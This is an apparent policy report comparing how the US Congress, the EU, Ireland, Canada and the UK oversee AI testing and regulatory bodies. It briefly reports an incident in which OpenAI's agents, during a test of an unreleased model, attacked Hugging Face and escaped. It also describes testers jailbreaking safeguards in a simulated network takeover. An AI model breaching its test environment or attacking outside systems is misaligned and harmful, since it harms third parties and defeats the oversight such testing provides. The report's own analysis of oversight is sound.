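Other members want testing to be compulsory. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, or risk fines of at least $1 million a day.

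The Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, which have powerful computers and scientists who already handle secrets. It also has no mission to promote commerce. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the existing centre there for similar reasons. Secrecy alone is a weak argument for the move, because the centre's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified settings. A second federal evaluator would also compete with the centre for the same few specialists. The main difference is the legal obligation, which Congress could also attach to the centre.

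The American AI Security Act, which the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, review AI models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The safeguard would therefore depend on Congress paying for enough testers. By contrast, Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to share models for up to 30 days and rules out compulsory licensing.

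Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It relies on private verifiers, which the Commerce Department would license. Each very large developer would have to hire one and give it unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend development, release or internal use. Licensing might offset the verifiers' dependence on the companies that pay them, since a verifier could presumably lose its licence for poor work.

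| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Compulsory? | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | The centre, in NIST | No | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | The centre, in NIST | No | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Energy Department | Yes | Not passed by the Senate |
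| FRONTIER Act (House) | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Yes, for the largest developers | Referred to two committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (House) | NSA | Yes | Referred to two committees |

The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced on 23 July, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would not create an evaluator. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems already offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the proposed power might not have applied.

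### Hearings, probes and audits

Congress has examined developers more actively than the centre. In September Senator Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He has also sponsored a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy to let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Company records showing how an agent escaped could therefore inform his bill. He would learn less about whether federal testers had seen a warning sign unless he also questioned the centre.

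The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, could help oversee the centre, but recent bills would mostly give it other work. The Senate bill would have the GAO's head identify risks and obstacles relating to AI and federal agencies, under a heading about barriers to innovation. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have had the GAO assess how well the government is adopting AI, according to FedScoop. H.R. 9363 gives the GAO no task.

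A congressional committee can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for an audit under existing law. Like Britain's National Audit Office, the GAO could count the models that developers withheld or supplied late. It could also establish who decided in June to keep the centre's results from the public.

### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will control committees and their subpoena powers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate many subjects, including how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Republicans will lose their chairmanships, so Hawley's probe may depend on Democrats who share his interest.

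Democrats have not agreed who should lead this work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A single panel could build up expertise, as Australia's parliamentary committees hoped a permanent committee would. But it might only be able to advise the established committees, which can already approve bills. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to look into the causes of incidents but cannot compel anyone to answer.

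Every bill in the table will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, a change Obernolte has not yet accepted. Democrats may have to choose between having him as a sponsor and keeping their own version of the bill.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 senators to overcome delaying tactics, and overriding a veto takes 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump would probably veto a law that made testing compulsory, given his order of 2 June. Congress has a better chance of using the annual spending act to raise the centre's budget and require it to publish its assessments, because a president who objected would have to veto funding for several departments.

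## How do the European, Irish and Canadian parliaments oversee AI bodies?

The European Union already has a public body that can demand access to an AI model and penalise a developer that refuses. Several bills in the US Congress would create a body with the same powers. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can question the EU body but cannot give it orders. Ireland's parliament has a firm legal right to question the head of the country's new AI office, although other regulators hold most of the powers. Canada has an institute to test models, but the bill that would have created a regulator alongside it lapsed in January 2025.

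### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 within its digital policy department rather than as a separate agency. The office's staff are Commission officials, and its director answers to a commissioner through the department's management.

The office's powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that applies directly in every member state. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for Irish legislators, that the Commission enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose models through the AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the remaining rules, including those on AI used in recruitment.

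The Act puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models passed some time ago. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. An investigation could go through several stages.

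The office would normally begin by asking the developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the results are bad enough, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

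Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model even if the model is harmless, which gives its testers leverage that their British and American counterparts lack.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office on evaluation methods. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. An alert gives the office grounds to investigate but does not oblige it to. Before acting on an alert, the Commission must inform a board of representatives from national governments. It does not have to inform Parliament, so MEPs might never learn that the experts had issued an alert and the office had decided not to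 evaluate the model.

### What the powers do not reach

Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The office can act quickly once a model is on the market, but it will often depend on what the developer has already told it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Companies that sign it promise to send the office a safety report by the time they release a model, with limited exceptions. Most of the leading American developers signed. Meta refused, so it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

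The office also could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 on the same terms as a model on sale in Europe, because Anthropic had not given it to anyone outside the United States. A British right of access would face the same difficulty.

The law is also less clear about accidents before release. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. The Commission could argue that a developer with other models on the European market must manage risks from their development too. A company facing a large fine would probably contest that in court.

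The office needs technical staff as well as legal powers. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help it test for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. This could help, but the office also has to supervise developers, answer their lawyers and coordinate national authorities, so it cannot spend all its time on testing as UK AISI can.

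### How MEPs question the office

Under the EU treaties the Commission must reply to Parliament's questions, orally or in writing. An MEP should receive an answer to a written question within six weeks, or three if the question has priority. The reply comes in a commissioner's name, so an MEP who asks what the AI Office's testers found does not hear from the testers directly. A British MP who asks the minister, Kanishka Narayan, has much the same problem.

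The internal market and civil liberties committees, which led Parliament's work on the Act, do most of the regular scrutiny. In 2024 they agreed to form a joint working group because they were concerned about how openly the AI Office was recruiting staff and what part civil society would play, according to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*. The group first met in October 2024 under Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. By January 2025 Benifei had reported problems to the internal market committee. The main complaints were a lack of transparency and resources, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*, which covers the monitoring of both the AI Act and a separate law on digital markets.

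On 4 February 2026, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, presented the Digital Omnibus on AI to the working group and discussed it with members, according to the European Parliament's summary. The Commission had proposed this set of amendments in November 2025. They would delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover areas such as employment and border control. At the same meeting, experts drafting a separate code on labelling AI-generated content reported their progress.

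The head of the office appeared before MEPs to explain a change to the law. Members could not question her about how she had used the office's enforcement powers because it did not yet have them. The summary mentions an exchange but omits the questions and answers. The group does report back to its parent committees, in sessions the public can watch online.

The meeting still mattered because the Commission needed Parliament's approval for its proposal. MEPs and national governments negotiated changes and agreed a text in May, which Parliament approved in June. The text bans AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It also centralises enforcement for general-purpose AI in the AI Office, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). An MEP who thought the office too secretive could have tried to attach a reporting duty to those new responsibilities.

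The group also hears from people outside the Commission. On 4 March it took evidence from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose independent authority polices EU institutions' use of AI. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) describes that role and gives MEPs a data protection authority's view of enforcement. His office could investigate if the Commission used an unlawful AI system on its own staff. No equivalent authority supervises how the AI Office evaluates OpenAI's models, although a developer can challenge the Office's decisions in the EU's courts.

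### Money and the limits on MEPs

Parliament agrees the EU's annual budget with national governments. It can put part of the Commission's money in reserve until the Commission meets a condition, which is a useful way to press for more testers or better reports. After the money is spent, the budgetary control committee examines the accounts with help from the European Court of Auditors, and Parliament decides whether to approve the Commission's management of the budget. MEPs vote separately on the accounts of many EU agencies, but not on the AI Office's, because it belongs to the Commission. The office's spending is a tiny part of the total.

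MEPs cannot order the office to test a particular model. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any other institution, and staff rules forbid their officials to do so. Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry into suspected failures to apply EU law, but Commission officials who appear before one speak on the Commission's behalf and follow its instructions. Parliament can also dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would be too severe a response to a badly run evaluation.

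These limits protect developers from an MEP who wants to punish an unpopular company, but not the office from commissioners, who also have to consider trade with the United States and the growth of European technology firms. Because the office is part of the Commission, the Commission will be assessing part of itself when it reports to Parliament, as it must by August 2028, on whether the office works well and has enough powers.

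National parliaments have even less influence over the office, although it supervises models used in their countries. The working group's co-chairs invited their members to discuss AI on 14 and 15 April 2026, according to a report by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. National parliaments have more control over the bodies their own governments create to enforce the rest of the Act.

### Ireland's committee and its AI office

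Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, has a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with members from both houses. It held hearings between June and November 2025 and published its first interim report that December. One of the report's 85 recommendations is to make the committee permanent. Members wanted an immediate, coordinated approach across government, led by a national AI office that was due to open by August 2026, according to the broadcaster RTÉ.

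On 9 June 2026 the committee published a second interim report with 39 recommendations. It wanted the AI office to be independent of any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). Two days later the committee had a new chair, Naoise Ó Cearúil, who had worked in the AI industry for several years. Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, appointed Ó Cearúil, a member of his own party. In the British House of Commons, MPs elect the chairs of most select committees, which makes it easier for a chair to embarrass the government.

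The committee's second report came out about a week before the government published its bill to create the office, too late to have much effect on the draft. The enterprise committee had held four days of hearings on an outline of the bill but had not yet published its conclusions when the first main debate was due on 24 June. Lynch and Davis told members that they had not had time to compare other countries' arrangements as fully as they had planned. President Catherine Connolly signed the act on 21 July, and Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that Parliament had made no changes to it.

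The office has much of the independence that the AI committee wanted for it. It is a separate legal body with a board, and the act makes it independent in its functions. But the committee probably did not bring this about. Mondaq's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) identifies only one notable change to the institutional design since February, and that change concerned the office's powers.

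The minister for enterprise can still direct the office in writing to follow government policy on AI. He cannot use this power over fines or the office's work coordinating other regulators, and he must put any direction before both houses, which is a useful safeguard. When Peter Kyle instructed UK AISI to change its work in 2025, he had no duty to tell Parliament.

The provisions on committees are stronger still. The office's chief executive must give evidence to the Committee of Public Accounts whenever it asks in writing, on matters such as the office's accounts and how efficiently it uses its resources. He must also appear before other committees on request. He can decline to discuss a matter that is before a court or tribunal, and if a committee disagrees, the High Court decides. The office must publish an annual report, and the state auditor examines its accounts. Liam Byrne spent the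 summer of 2026 waiting for a date from UK AISI, which a law like this would have prevented.

### An office with few powers of its own

The Irish committees can readily question the office, but its chief executive may have little to tell them about dangerous models, because Ireland leaves supervising frontier models to the AI Office in Brussels. The Irish office coordinates more than a dozen authorities, including the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, which enforce the Act in their own fields. The February outline would also have made it a market surveillance authority, the Act's term for a body that checks whether AI systems comply. The bill dropped this, although Mondaq points out that EU law requires the country's single point of contact to be such an authority. In July the government was reportedly planning to restore the designation by ministerial order.

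The office keeps a register of prohibited uses of AI and serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Committees could use it to ask whether the same kind of failure was occurring in several industries, which a single regulator might miss. They would learn less from it about an escaped frontier model, because developers report systemic incidents mainly to the EU's AI Office.

According to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026), the first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The body's seven-member board includes two academics, a civil servant from the enterprise department and a senior director of Shutterstock, which sells images. Board members must declare their interests and leave the room when they have a material stake in a decision, and an AI committee might reasonably ask how often that happens.

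The committee's proposal that the office lead on AI across government has had less success. The act lets the office advise the minister and coordinate regulators, but it cannot tell a health or education department how to use AI. In October Martin planned to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). A prime minister can settle disputes between departments more easily than a new public body can. But cabinet committees meet in private, so legislators may find it harder to trace who made a decision.

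The AI committee's third interim report covered elections and public trust. *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) reported allegations of a dispute over the draft while members were finishing it in October. The published version still contains 64 recommendations, including a ban on smart glasses that can film people secretly and criminal liability for those who build systems able to make intimate images of real people without consent, according to *В Ирландия предлагат забрана на умните очила заради тайното заснемане*, a report by Bulgaria's public broadcaster (БНТ Новини).

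The committee also proposed a rapid-response procedure that would bring the electoral commission, the media regulator and the AI office together when someone uses AI to interfere in an election. It had in mind a fake news video from the 2025 presidential campaign, which announced that Connolly had withdrawn. This is a practical job for a coordinating office, because no single regulator is responsible for both elections and broadcasting.

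Ireland depends heavily on the American technology companies that have their European headquarters there, and some witnesses think this affects its regulators. In November, music industry representatives told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad see Ireland as having a light touch on AI regulation for that reason. Committee member James Geoghegan called the remarks "fairly charged", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). The music industry has its own interest in stricter rules, and Ireland's reputation is weak evidence of how its regulators behave. The committee decided to raise the matter with the enterprise department, but it could learn more by asking each authority how many investigations it has opened.

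### Canada's institute without a law

In November 2024, Canada announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and study their risks (Hemmadi, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). The government gave it C$50 million over five years. The institute belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. It carries out some work through the National Research Council, a federal research agency, and funds academic research through CIFAR, a research charity.

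The government had also meant to regulate AI. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill that would also have reformed privacy law. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. Critics objected to two parts of the plan. The bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later, and the new AI and data commissioner, who would have helped to enforce the rules, would have worked inside the industry department, under the same minister who promoted the AI industry.

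The bill made no specific provision for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared five months after it was introduced. The minister proposed substantial amendments in late 2023 to cover such models, but the House of Commons industry committee was still working through the bill a year later. On 6 January 2025, when the institute was less than two months old, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including this one. No Canadian AI law requires developers to show the institute's scientists their models or to act on any danger the scientists find.

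Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI after the 2025 election and speaks for the institute in the Commons. Officials prepare notes to help ministers answer MPs' questions there. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) includes a suggested reply to the question of why the government created the institute, which is that safety is "critical to building public trust in AI systems". That question is easy to answer, and an MP would learn more by asking which developers had given the institute an unreleased model.

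Since autumn 2025, two Commons committees have had the chance to ask. The ethics committee is studying the challenges of AI and its regulation. It heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, in January 2026 and questioned Solomon on 5 February (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). The Commons' rules require an opposition MP to chair this committee, so the government has less control over its agenda. The industry committee is studying AI in strategic industries, including its risks and regulation, and was still taking evidence on 1 June (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

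The Senate's social affairs committee is examining AI, including privacy, safety and social effects. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, told senators about the three national AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript. The government funds these research centres to strengthen Canadian AI, but they do not test models on its behalf. Witnesses from two of them gave evidence on 25 March (Senate of Canada, 2026). Their researchers can explain how models fail, but senators who want to know about the safety institute's access to developers need to hear from its staff or Solomon.

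None of the three committees made the institute the subject of its study. That is understandable for a small and recent body, but members must therefore fit questions about it among others on jobs, privacy and investment. Solomon later said, in 2026, that the institute was looking at OpenAI's protocols, according to CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. A committee could ask him whether the company chose what to hand over, and whether he will publish the institute's conclusions. It could put the same questions to OpenAI, which has no legal duty to let the institute look at anything.

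The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Who tests frontier models | Who enforces | Which committees can question them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Office and experts it appoints; developers must also test their own models | The Commission, through the AI Office, for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other rules | Internal market and civil liberties committees, with their joint working group; budgetary control committee on spending |
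| Ireland | No national body; the EU's AI Office is responsible | Sector regulators, which the Irish AI office coordinates | Joint Committee on AI; enterprise committee; Committee of Public Accounts |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, if developers agree | No AI regulator; existing laws such as privacy law apply | Commons industry and ethics committees; Senate social affairs committee |

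## Should the institute that tests models also regulate them?

The European Commission's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law on their developers. Australia's government plans to divide those jobs between its institute and a new regulator. Britain has an institute that tests models but nobody who can act on its results before a model is released, and its politicians disagree about who should.

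There are four competing designs. The government has so far defended an institute without statutory powers that works alongside the existing regulators. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the institute the regulator. The Commons business committee, like the Australian government, wants a separate regulator that takes advice from the institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one independent statutory body to oversee AI across the whole economy.

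### The case for existing regulators

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, put the government's case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. He argued that governments regulate better when they address particular harms. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said companies had the same legal responsibilities whether they used AI or linear regression, a much older statistical method. Regulators would mostly check compliance after release, while UK AISI would examine the leading models beforehand and keep in touch with regulators such as Ofcom.

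The same model carries different risks in different uses, which is a good reason to leave regulation to specialists. A witness told a parliamentary committee that using a language model to write poetry is different from using it to recommend medical treatment, and a health regulator already knows how to recognise bad treatment. The government's view has some support from its opponents. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a record of debates, quotes a peer from the last government who opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to promote growth and innovation.

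Regulators divide their work by how people use a product, which works less well for an unreleased model because it has no users. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system because of serious risks in its design, Narayan could name only the legal conditions on automated decision-making. Those conditions protect people from unfair decisions about them, but would not help with a model that could break into a hospital's network.

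Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, then asked whether the government had finished the review of regulatory gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen any single review for AI. He said ministers had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots and were seeking powers to close that gap. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps. The government was therefore relying on existing regulators without having shown that their powers were sufficient.

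Their resources also vary widely. Three weeks earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had questioned Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, said it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and could meet the challenge. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, said its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years. That was the minimum the commission needed to carry out its legal duties in 2012, and it has since taken on more. The government appears to spend roughly £60 million a year on UK AISI, more than three times the commission's budget.

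Stephenson gave an example of what an underfunded regulator might miss. The tax authority had used travel data to find parents who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases it flagged, the parents had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, where nobody recorded their return. An evaluation of a frontier model would not have found this mistake. The equality commission might have, but Stephenson said it lacked the money to do all it wanted on AI.

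William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office was more comfortable with his position. He said his office had enough power to intervene and would soon gain more, including the power to require technical reports and compel witnesses, but not the power to veto a product before release.

When Donelan founded Britain's institute in 2023, she wrote that understanding the risks of advanced models would "then inform our regulatory framework". A few months later her government said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models, Computer Weekly reported. Narayan told the human rights committee that he had seen no reason to redesign the institute to improve its access, which he called unparalleled, though he would keep the question under review. About six months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Yet on 30 November Andy Burnham was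 still, in the words of 10 Downing Street, "offering the expertise" of the institute to companies that wanted an independent evaluation, which left companies free to decline.

### One regulator for all of AI

Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, telling the three regulators that both can do enormous good and serious damage, and that no developed country would manage without a medicines regulator. Her committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, later recommended a single AI body with power to set codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before release. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights*, a summary for businesses, that the body could also test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

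Narayan preferred to compare AI with the internet, but that comparison may not help his case. In a debate published by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked at Ofcom recalled that Britain held back from regulating the internet to encourage innovation. In the MP's view, a few large companies took it over, and the public got neither the variety nor the safety it might have wanted. The MP also doubted that existing enforcement would suit AI, because it relies on audits of services that people provide.

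The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, also looks to older safety regimes. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), it wants AI regulation to match that of aviation and pharmaceuticals. It would judge any bill partly by who decides what "safe AI" means.

The comparison with medicines is a better argument for prior approval than for a single regulator. A medicines regulator deals with one kind of product, with a stated use and a fixed recipe, whereas an AI regulator would have to cover recruitment software, prison profiling and models that can write computer viruses. Ludlam and her colleagues warn that such a body could lack specialist knowledge of each industry, and point out that developers keep updating AI products after release. Breeze said that if a coordinating body were created, Ofcom would want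 it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

A body that delegated most of its work could still be useful. The human rights committee found that nobody coordinates AI regulation in Britain, so people harmed by a system may not know where to complain. One organisation could take every complaint and pass it to the right regulator. Stephenson advised first giving the existing regulators enough money to do their own work and to cooperate. That would cost less than a new institution, but there would still be no regulator responsible for unreleased models.

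### Turning the institute into the regulator

ControlAI proposed a narrower change in a briefing written before the government broke up its science department. The change would make UK AISI an "independent AI regulator" under that department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. But a regulator under a department is independent only to the extent that the law stops ministers from directing it.

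MPs have shown interest in giving the institute more power, and Onwurah asked Narayan in February whether he planned to put it on a statutory footing. An act could do that, and even give the institute a right to examine models, without letting it punish anybody. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes something similar. It argues that UK AISI should become an independent technical body, not a regulator, and should improve testing methods, promote international standards and help others assess developers' safety practices.

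ControlAI's plan is attractive because the people who understood a dangerous result could act on it the same day, without first having to persuade another organisation.

### The business committee's division of work

A test can show what a model does, but not how much risk the public should accept for its benefits. SCL reports that the business committee would leave that decision to ministers because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

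Suppose ministers banned companies from releasing any model that can take over a business's network unaided, unless its safeguards reliably stop the public from using that ability. UK AISI would test the model in a simulated attack and try to get round the safeguards. It would report how often the model succeeded, how long its testers needed to find a jailbreak, and how certain they were of these results. The regulator would then decide whether the model complied with the rule and, if not, what the developer had to do.

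Testing and regulating are hard to separate completely. In the institute's 32-step simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 got much further when testers gave it a larger computing budget. A tester who chose the budget could therefore decide whether a model passed. Ministers would have to set the test conditions as well as the limit, and they would need the institute's help.

The institute is already moving towards writing rules. Burnham has said that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments adopt them, UK AISI will be testing models against standards it drafted. This is sensible enough, since few other people in government could draft them, but ministers would still need to decide how much risk the standards allow.

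A bigger weakness is that UK AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. Ministers would set the limits and also employ the scientists whose evidence might show that the limits were too loose. The committee's plan would work better if Parliament also adopted the Tony Blair Institute's idea and made UK AISI independent of ministers. The regulator would also need some freedom, because ministers have not yet defined unacceptable harms, and a regulator that could enforce only their limits could not act on a danger they had not thought of.

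### Would developers tell a regulator less?

The main argument against giving the institute enforcement powers is that it would learn less from developers than it does now if it could fine them. This follows if developers can lawfully withhold what testers need and share more with a body that cannot punish them.

Parliament can change the first premise by creating a right of access that obliges companies to hand over models or test records. The argument still has some force for informal help, which testers often value most, because a law cannot make an engineer mention a suspicion that she has not written down.

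The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Developers have given UK AISI much that they were not required to give. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it requested to their latest models. UK AISI had no power to punish developers then or when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so lacking that power has not been enough to secure access.

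The Information Commissioner's Office is a useful comparison because it can fine companies. Malcolm told MPs and peers that his staff spend much of their time working with developers while products are still being designed, and that this is among the most effective things they do. For five years the office has run a "sandbox" in which companies try out products under its supervision. Malcolm was judging his own organisation, so his account calls for some caution, but companies do seem willing to talk to a regulator when they want to know how to stay within the law, and a body without powers cannot give them that reassurance.

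Separating the institute from the regulator would help developers speak frankly only if the law limited what the institute could pass on. If UK AISI forwarded everything it learned, a developer would be as exposed as if the two were one body, but the regulator would know too little to act if it received nothing. Parliament could require the institute to report serious dangers while keeping a developer's informal remarks out of any penalty case. Australia's joint committee has recommended similar protection for incident reports, and both would lead to disputes over where the regulator got its evidence.

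### Are there enough experts for two bodies?

People who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce, and developers pay them more than the government does. If a regulator and an institute competed for the same few scientists, both could end up weaker. This is an argument for merging the two, and it would also count against every plan for a new organisation.

A testing institute and a regulator would need only some of the same staff. The regulator would need people who could understand the institute's results, or it would have to accept them on trust. But most of a regulator's work is for lawyers, investigators and auditors, who check whether a company kept its records, reported an incident on time or followed its own safety plan. An institute that became a regulator would have to hire them as well, and its scientists would probably spend more of their time preparing legal cases.

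Ofcom has 60 AI specialists, which shows that a British regulator can recruit technical staff. A regulator for frontier models alone would supervise only a handful of companies and could borrow scientists from UK AISI for a year or two at a time. It would not need to build all its own tests, because it could use the institute's evaluation tools. Non-profit groups around the world already do, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

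The shortage is a more serious problem for the single body that the human rights committee wants. That body would need people who understand hospitals, recruitment and policing, as well as people who can test a frontier model. If it hired them from existing regulators, those regulators could lose much of the specialist knowledge that the body was supposed to coordinate.

### Would a regulator defend its own mistakes?

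If the same body tests a model, allows its release and later receives reports of harm, it has an incentive to doubt the reports, because accepting them would mean admitting that its tests or its decision had been wrong.

UK AISI mostly avoids this problem at present because it declines to approve or reject models, so it has no approvals to defend. People would hold a regulator responsible for a release whether it granted permission or only let the release go ahead. If the two jobs were separate, the regulator would still defend its decisions, but the testers would be free to say that they had warned it. In a combined body, a scientist who thought the decision was wrong would have to contradict her own employer.

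The problem would be worst if the same organisation also wrote the policy. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said a single regulator should "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. That regulator would be the body best placed to discover any mistakes in its own policy.

UK AISI investigated itself after its testing accident in July 2026. Under ControlAI's plan, it would also have had to decide whether it had broken its own rules. A separate regulator could have investigated it like any other organisation that runs dangerous tests.

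### Does dependence soften the findings?

The opposite worry is that the institute's testers, as things stand, may report unwelcome findings too gently because they need developers' goodwill and know that a company can withdraw it.

Little in the institute's published work suggests this. Its reports on developers' safeguards and its directors' letter to Burnham were both blunt. But a warning about the whole industry does not single out any company, and a report that a model is unusually good at hacking can even advertise it. The real test is what the institute privately tells a developer about a serious flaw in a product that is about to launch, which outsiders cannot check.

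The institute's superiors may also be polite. The Cabinet Office's September statement about Anthropic was diplomatic and left out Mythos 5.1. The government would have had less need for diplomacy if it had had a right to examine the model.

This argument is stronger for a legal right of access than for a merger. Testers with that right would not need to please a developer, even if another organisation imposed the fines. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats access and the power to halt a release as two of the ten gaps it identifies, and Parliament could give them to different bodies.

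### A dangerous discovery one week before release

Suppose a developer intends to release a model next Monday. Government testers find that it can take over a well-defended company's network, and that a jailbreak lets an ordinary customer use this ability. The developer says it has improved its filters and still wants to release the model. The table shows what would happen under each design. For the three designs that need a new law, Parliament is assumed to have given the testers a right of access and followed ordinary British practice on appeals and annual reports.

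| Design | Who learns of it | Who can delay the release | Who hears an appeal | What Parliament is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute beside existing regulators | The developer and ministers | Only the developer | Nobody, since there is no order to appeal against | What ministers or the institute choose to publish |
| Institute as regulator | Its own enforcement staff and the developer | The institute | A tribunal or the High Court | An annual report, and evidence from the director on request |
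| Separate regulator advised by the institute | The developer, the regulator and ministers | The regulator | A tribunal or the High Court | The regulator's annual report; ministers answer for the limits |
| Single statutory AI body | The body and the developer | The body, by refusing approval or ordering a delay | A tribunal or the High Court | An annual report, and evidence from the body's head on request |

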